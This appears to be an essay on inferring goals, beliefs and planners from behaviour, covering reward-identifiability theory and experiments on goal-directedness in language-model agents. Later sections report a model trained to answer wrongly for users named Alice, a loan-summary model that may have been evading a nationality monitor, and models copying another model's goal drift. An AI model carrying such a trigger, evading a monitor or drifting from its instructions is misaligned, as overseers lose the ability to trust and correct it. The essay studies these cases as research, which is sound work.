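1. Running this pair's planner on its reward produces the policy. By the same reasoning as the bound on K, the policy therefore has a program only slightly longer than L.
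2. A few added instructions turn that program into any of the absurd pairs. The greedy pair needs a line that gives 1 to an action if it matches the program's output and 0 if not, and a loop that finds the highest score. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. The indifferent pair needs only an instruction to ignore the reward.
3. These additions have the same length for every policy. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a constant longer than L, and it cannot be shorter, because L is the minimum.

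Reversing both a person's supposed goal and their way of planning also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If Anna seems to want to catch her train and plans reasonably well, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting to miss it and planning so perversely that she usually catches it.

How much the constant matters depends on the case. In Python, the additions for the greedy pair take about 50 characters, or 400 bits. For the robot among blocked cells, the sensible description takes about 2,400 bits, and a greedy pair built from it takes about 2,800. The sensible description is therefore simpler, although a different programming language could shrink or reverse the difference. On the open grid, the rule for a robot that always makes its sideways moves first takes 640 bits. The greedy pair built from that rule takes about 1,040 bits, which makes the absurd pair simpler than the sensible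 description.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that people are like the robot on the open grid. A reasonable account of a person has to separate preference from bias, which requires information that is not in the policy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to show how much of each price came from the digits and how much from a liking for chocolate.

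Other measures of simplicity do not help much. A standard one adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. The greedy planner runs the policy once for each possible action, which is four times for the robot, so this measure adds only two bits. Limiting only the reward's length does not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's length does not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet this requirement.

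All these pairs make the same predictions as long as the person doesn't change, since each reproduces the whole policy. They differ once somebody uses the reward without the planner. If Anna gets a better timetable, the sensible pair predicts that she will catch more trains. A helper who accepted the reversed reward would hide the timetable from her.

### Assumptions that choose between the pairs

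Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what might decide between goals that fit the same behaviour. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls rather than folds. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

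If we had Alice's program, we could use it to settle the question. One possible program calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Reading the program helps only if the variables mean what their names suggest, which would be hard to establish in a brain. Without the program, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. If she folds a hand she is sure to win, she probably wants him to have the money.

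That "probably" depends on assuming that Alice acts sensibly when the choice is obvious, since an anti-rational planner could also explain her folding. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and argue that we cannot get them from observation alone. Animal experiments also rely on them. When a rat stops pressing for food that made it ill, we conclude that it had been pressing to get the food. In doing so, we assume that illness makes food less attractive to the rat.

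Researchers can weaken the assumptions without removing them. They might assume that a person uses the same planner in many tasks, learn that planner from tasks where they already know what the person wants, and then apply it to other tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and others had significant practical difficulties when they tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps.

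### McCarthy's cryptogram

McCarthy expected much less trouble. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker guesses the kind of cipher and part of the translation, and stops after finding a cipher that produces the cryptogram from a plausible message. Nobody proves the solution is unique, but people almost never find two different ones unless the cryptogram is very short. Similarly, McCarthy thought there would probably not be radically different but equally good ways to ascribe beliefs to any system of practical interest. If there were, he argued, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we ascribe to people we know.

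The analogy also shows that his expectation depends on limiting what the planner can be. If the cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, about 30 letters of English are usually enough to determine the message, because hardly any wrong substitution produces readable text. If each letter of the message has its own random shift, as in a one-time pad, every message of the right length fits, however long the cryptogram. A planner that can be anything is like a one-time pad. The simplest solution of all is that there is no cipher and the gibberish is the message, which corresponds to the greedy planner with a copy of the policy as its reward. Codebreakers reject this solution because they expect a message to make sense.

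McCarthy has similar expectations of a good ascription. Beliefs should change reasonably and be as consistent as possible, behaviour should be somewhat rational given the goals, and the ascription should be economical. He also prefers an ascription that applies to a whole family of machines. The rationality criterion counts against the anti-greedy planner, which always does the worst thing by its own standard. The preference for families counts against a reward copied from one policy, because that reward fits only machines that behave in exactly the same way.

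McCarthy therefore conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann less than he seems to. They too accept that people often agree about each other's preferences, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. McCarthy's criteria state some of those assumptions. The three still disagree about how far such criteria settle the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision problem. So observers may agree that Anna wants to catch her train but disagree about how irrational she is about money.

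McCarthy's evidence also comes from how people judge other people. Assumptions that work for people we know can mislead us about a machine, as when someone wrongly expects the blue-shooting robot to attack the projector.

### What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

Even an observer who knows the planner cannot recover the whole reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave behaviour as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is "potential shaping", which gives each state s a score Φ(s), with a score of zero for states that end the run, and changes the reward for each step to

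new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole route the added terms cancel, except for the score of the starting state, which is the same for every route. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose the robot on the grid gets an extra point for each step towards its target and loses one for each step away. If it starts four cells from the target, every route that arrives earns exactly four extra points. We cannot tell from its moves whether it values getting closer or only arriving, but for predicting its route this doesn't matter.

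A third change, which can matter a great deal, alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. This doesn't affect the robot's choices, because they depend only on the average. Suppose one action leads to room A half the time and to room B otherwise, and another gives a certain reward of 0.5. One robot values both rooms at 1. A second robot values A at 4 and B at −2, which also averages 1. Both always choose the first action. If someone changes the building so that this action always leads to B, the first robot keeps choosing it and the second switches to the other action. Watching them in the old building could not have revealed this difference. Rewards for events that never happen in the old building can also take any value without affecting behaviour there.

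Skalse and colleagues therefore judge ambiguity by what the observer wants to do with the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer for that purpose. All of these rewards lead to the same best policy for the old building, but they may lead to different predictions of behaviour in the altered one. Watching a system in several environments reduces the ambiguity if the observer knows its planner.

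Mistakes can also show how much an animal values a reward. A mouse that always chooses correctly takes the larger piece of cheese whether it is slightly larger or ten times as large. If the mouse instead errs less often as the difference grows, we can infer from its error rate how much it values the extra cheese. But we need to know its reliability, β, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves its behaviour unchanged.

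### Errors from a wrong model of the planner

Any assumed model of how people plan is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate study whether a slight error in the model of how rewards lead to behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward, and they derive exact conditions for the models researchers use most. They also report experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and improving the models reduced those errors.

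Observers often misjudge how people value future rewards. Most methods for inferring goals assume exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, so that a day's delay matters much more now than a month from now. Suppose Anna prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. An observer who assumes exponential discounting predicts that she will still choose to wait on day 30. If she discounts hyperbolically, she may take the £100 instead, even though the inferred goal fitted her earlier choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines what observers can infer about the rewards of people who discount in this way.

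An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considers. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and others showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. Suppose a commuter drives the long way round every day because she wrongly believes that the bridge is closed. An observer who assumes she knows it is open will conclude that she likes the scenery. He will predict her route correctly until a colleague tells her the bridge is open, when she will start to use it and he will still expect her to go the long way.

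### When to rely on the rule

If we know the program and can trace it, we should use it to predict what the system does in unusual conditions. This matters most when the system cannot detect a change that affects its sensors or the results of its actions, as with the lens. We should also suspect a goal that needs a new exception after every surprise. A table of past responses may also predict better than a goal when the same situation keeps recurring, as with the triangle that always took one route.

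A rule inferred only from past behaviour is no more reliable in new conditions than an inferred goal. Someone who saw only Fabre's most persistent wasp might infer a two-state automaton that never escapes from its loop, and would be wrong about many other wasps. Someone who saw the robot only in ordinary rooms might infer the rule "if there is a blue object in front of it, it fires". This stimulus-response rule includes no goal, but it fails as soon as the lens is put on. The correct rule is based on what the camera registers, and the observer has to read the program or try something like the lens to discover that.

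## Language-model agents and how far goals explain what they do

The blue-shooting robot's program is short enough to read, so we can work out what the robot will do when someone fits the lens. A language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, also has a program, and anyone can download some of these models in full. But the program is mostly billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read them and predict how the model will respond to a new request. Many people therefore describe language models by their goals, especially when a model works as an agent, which repeatedly chooses an action and uses the result to choose the next one.

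A learned reaction may describe a model's behaviour as well as a goal does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention a model that researchers had trained to give wrong answers if the user's name is Alice. "It wants to mislead Alice" and "if the name is Alice, answer wrongly" predict the same answers, but Smith and colleagues think the second is probably the right description. A model can also pursue the goal in its instructions most of the time and react to some cue the rest of the time.

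### A maze written out as text

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it much the same problem as the robot among blocked cells. The model receives the whole layout as rows of symbols, with its own position marked A and the target marked G, and is told to reach G in as few steps as possible. It reasons briefly, names one of four moves and then receives the new layout. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, so it needs no memory of earlier moves, and a stimulus-response rule with some randomness could describe its behaviour in full. The question is whether "reach the target by the shortest path" is a good short description of that enormous rule.

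The grids were between 7 and 15 cells across, with six densities of wall, from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two cells. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path, and on the largest 78.7%. The figure was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in the mazes. Only one move is best at each point in such a maze, so choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time. The goal therefore predicts single moves well, but not whole routes. If the mistakes in mazes were independent, the model would make ten correct moves in a row less than 2% of the time.

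Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged rows with columns, or swapped the starting point with the target, none of which made the task harder. The model did about equally well on the altered grids, so they conclude that it responds to the task rather than to accidental features of a layout.

This robustness is evidence against a list of memorised layouts, but it is compatible with many other rules. If the original grids have the target on the left as often as on the right, even a model that always went right would do equally well, on average, on the grids and their mirror images, though it would succeed on different ones. A stricter test would check on each grid whether the model's moves are transformed in the same way as the layout. The rule "go towards the target" would pass that test too, and it would also do worse with more walls. Arghal and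 colleagues compare the model with perfect play, but not with a short rule of this kind.

### Keys that open nothing

Some of the mazes had a locked door, and the model had to fetch a key to get through. It reached the target in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. A model following the rule "go towards the target" would have got stuck at the door, so the goal is clearly the better description here, although the prompt did explain that the key had to come first.

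Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. A system whose only goal is to reach the target should now ignore the key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time.

The model's behaviour fits neither the goal "reach the target by the shortest path", which predicts that a useless key makes no difference, nor the reaction "fetch any key in sight", which predicts that the model will collect the key every time. A goal that also gives keys a small value fits better, because the model would then tend to take a key that requires no detour and leave one that does. To test whether this goal explains more than the behaviour we have already seen, we could lengthen the detour and see if the model fetches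 the key less often.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained what keys do even when there was no door. Repeating the test without that explanation would help distinguish a learned reaction from a misreading of the instructions.

### Reading a map from the model's activity

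Some of the wrong moves might follow from false beliefs. For example, if the model places the target a row too low, it makes sense for it to go down one step too many. To look for such beliefs, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes the prompt. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict each grid cell's contents from these numbers. The probe's predictions form a map, which the researchers treat as the model's picture of the grid.

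The maps were blurred. The probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. It rarely missed the target but often marked neighbouring cells as the target too, and it was worse at finding walls. Its single best guess for the target was on average less than two cells from the true position, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves:

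| Grids | Moves that are best on the real grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that are best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cells across | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 15 cells across | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

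The same figures also give a reason to doubt this. If the model chose its moves from the decoded map, the map should predict them better than the real grid does, but averaged over the five grid sizes, the map predicts 82.5% of them and the real grid 86.9%. Any error in the map also changes which moves count as best, so some moves that are wrong on the real grid will match the map by luck. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest were right on the real grid. The maps did match more moves than the real grid when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the target, but each extra position gives a move another chance to count as best.

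A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model began to reason, and 66.5% of the time from those recorded afterwards. From the earlier activations, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, however, because routes have straight stretches, so repeatedly predicting the same direction would also beat it.

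A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model used what the probe found, Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the model or the target was in a different position and inserted them into the current run. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer always changed it, but that is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. So they found no single layer containing a map that the model acts on.

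Other experimenters have found that the prompt may already contain the information a probe detects. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes probes that predicted almost perfectly whether a model would ask a question or go ahead with a task. For one family of models, simple features of the prompt's text predicted this nearly as well. *PRISM* (2026) presents a more ambitious method that translates activations into a plain-language list of the model's current instructions and subgoals. Such a list helps to predict behaviour only if it contains information that an observer could not get from the prompt.

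### Ability and goal-directedness

Comparing a model with perfect play also doesn't distinguish a model that can't find the route from one that could find it but doesn't make the effort. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same problem, because a mouse with a poor sense of smell scores badly however much it wants the cheese. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues separate inability from lack of effort by testing a model on the parts of a task and using the results to predict how well it could do the whole.

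In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10%. The evaluation has three steps:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Simulate a builder who makes errors of this size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average result is what the model should achieve if it uses its full ability.
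3. Give the model the whole task and calculate

goal-directedness = (model's result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the simulated builder reaches 17.5 cm and the model reaches 16.5 cm. The score is then 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which now have newer successors. Besides building the tall tower, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they had to measure the blocks first, and sometimes they had to build despite random disruptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most of the others fell short, especially when they had to gather information. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks.

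Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built its towers without doing so. Three of its readings were 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. A single reading is typically off by about 1 cm, so these were too close to rank the blocks with any confidence. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the error.

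GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. They therefore scored lower for goal-directedness, a difference that raw performance alone would not have shown. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its ability predicted.

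A low score means that the model does worse than its stated goal predicts, even after we allow for its limited ability, but the score does not identify the cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short, in which case a second goal competes with the first. The models may also have learned to react to the wording of the task, taking many measurements when asked for a height and only one or two when asked for a tower.

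### Unknown goals and unknown beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that it is harder to attribute goals and beliefs to language models than to animals. They point out that if we know two of the three things, beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. A dog that wants food and believes the food is unguarded will probably take it. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so we can usually guess an animal's goal and then infer its beliefs from what it does.

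Even the dog's theft could be a reflex, triggered by the sight of food with no person in view. To test this, the owner could go behind a screen while the dog watches. If it is a reflex, the dog will eat, but if the dog believes its owner is still guarding the food, it should hold back. Smith and colleagues suggest a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps doing this when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned to whine.

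Tests like these are harder to interpret with a language model, because we are unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs. A new prompt may change what the model believes, or it may give the model a role to play. In a conversation, the model's words are its only actions, so we have no other behaviour to check them against.

Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides who gets the loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been trying to evade the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it only acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. We could tell the model that the monitor is off and see whether it mentions nationality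 again. If it doesn't, it may not have been trying to evade the monitor, or it may not believe that the monitor is off.

Rajcic and Søgaard add cases in which no behaviour could reveal a goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so even wandering at random is optimal for a mouse that wants cheese. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method might deal with such cases. It does so by giving no answer, because the best possible result equals the random one and the formula divides zero by zero. That seems right when nothing the mouse does can make a difference.

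The objection that the same behaviour fits narrow and broad goals is more serious for language models. GPT-OSS-20B's moves fit both the goal of reaching G and the goal of doing whatever the prompt asks. The two goals lead to the same moves until somebody changes the prompt.

### Changing the goal in the instructions

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) made such a change in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Their models traded shares in a simulation where the most profitable companies were never the cleanest. For 15 steps, the models had instructions to maximise profit. The experimenters then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. As with outcome devaluation in rats, a system that pursues the goal should change course.

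The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned before acting, but without reasoning it consistently kept buying profitable shares, as did Qwen3-235B. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had missed the change or had noticed it and stuck to the earlier pattern.

In another test, models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from its instructions. Models that had kept to the goal for 30 steps on their own often copied the drift. An observer needed to know the history in the prompt as well as the goal to predict what they would do. Most of the tested models, including GPT-5.1, which resisted the drift best, have since been replaced.

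### Predicting answers from beliefs and preferences

If both a model's goals and its beliefs are uncertain, the best test is to fix one and see how well the other predicts its behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) fixed the goal by stating it in the prompt. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas, including deciding which patients to test for kidney disease. For each case they asked three questions about how likely the disease was and 13 that called for a decision, such as whether to take a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. A model whose goal is to gain points should take this bet if it thinks the probability of disease is above 1/3.

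Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model had a single degree of belief about each case, estimated it from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that they had left out when fitting their model. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models, also came close to the threshold that the payoffs implied. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B applied different thresholds depending on whether the prompt described a bet, a cost or a probability, although the payoffs were equivalent.

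This is good evidence that a belief and a stated goal can describe a capable model briefly and accurately, at least for single decisions. But the belief can change while the model reasons. In a further test of two models, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case depended on the reasoning they had already written. Someone who has not seen that text lacks information that would help predict the answer, like an observer who missed the rat's last turn in the maze.

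Preferences have proved less reliable for predicting behaviour outside the kind of choice used to infer them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition.

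If the utilities worked as goals, the models should have written better for outcomes they valued highly. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred those texts 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The models could write better, because judges preferred their texts 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to do well. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, though they wrote worse when the money would go to something harmful. A utility function can therefore describe a model's choices accurately and still fail to predict how hard it works.

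Part of an apparent preference may also be decision error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fitting preferences and decision errors together predicts unseen choices better than fitting preferences alone. However, separating the two still depends on assumptions about how the model turns preferences into choices.

### Inconsistent mistakes and unfamiliar mazes

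Knowing a model's goal is little help in predicting mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and measured how much of their error was consistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time might have a wrong goal, a false belief or a fixed reaction. If its wrong answers vary, an observer can at best estimate how likely each one is. The inconsistent share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, most of which have since been replaced.

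*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) covers much newer models. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 50 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved seven, while none of three earlier models solved more than four. Neither of the newer models solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch and a gate. In the other 15, the length of the route made almost no difference to how far they got.

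Both models failed because they applied a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object. We could call this a learned reaction, or say that the models wanted to reach the exit but had a false belief about how the object worked. Either way, an observer who knows only the goal will expect them to succeed, so predicting the failure requires knowing which convention they are following. Success also does not prove that an agent's world model is correct. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), about a model learning to play a game, warns that a player can reach the goal by following a wrong rule.

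All the failures of the two newer models ended in a stall, and GPT-6 Astra kept circling through areas it had already explored. Arghal and colleagues had seen something similar when they hid distant cells from GPT-OSS-20B and from GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model that has since been replaced. Both models went back towards dead ends they had already found, although the prompt contained a full record of their moves. Their written reasoning was almost entirely about the current position and rarely mentioned earlier moves. For these runs, a rule based on the cells visible from the model's current position would probably predict its next step better than the goal does.
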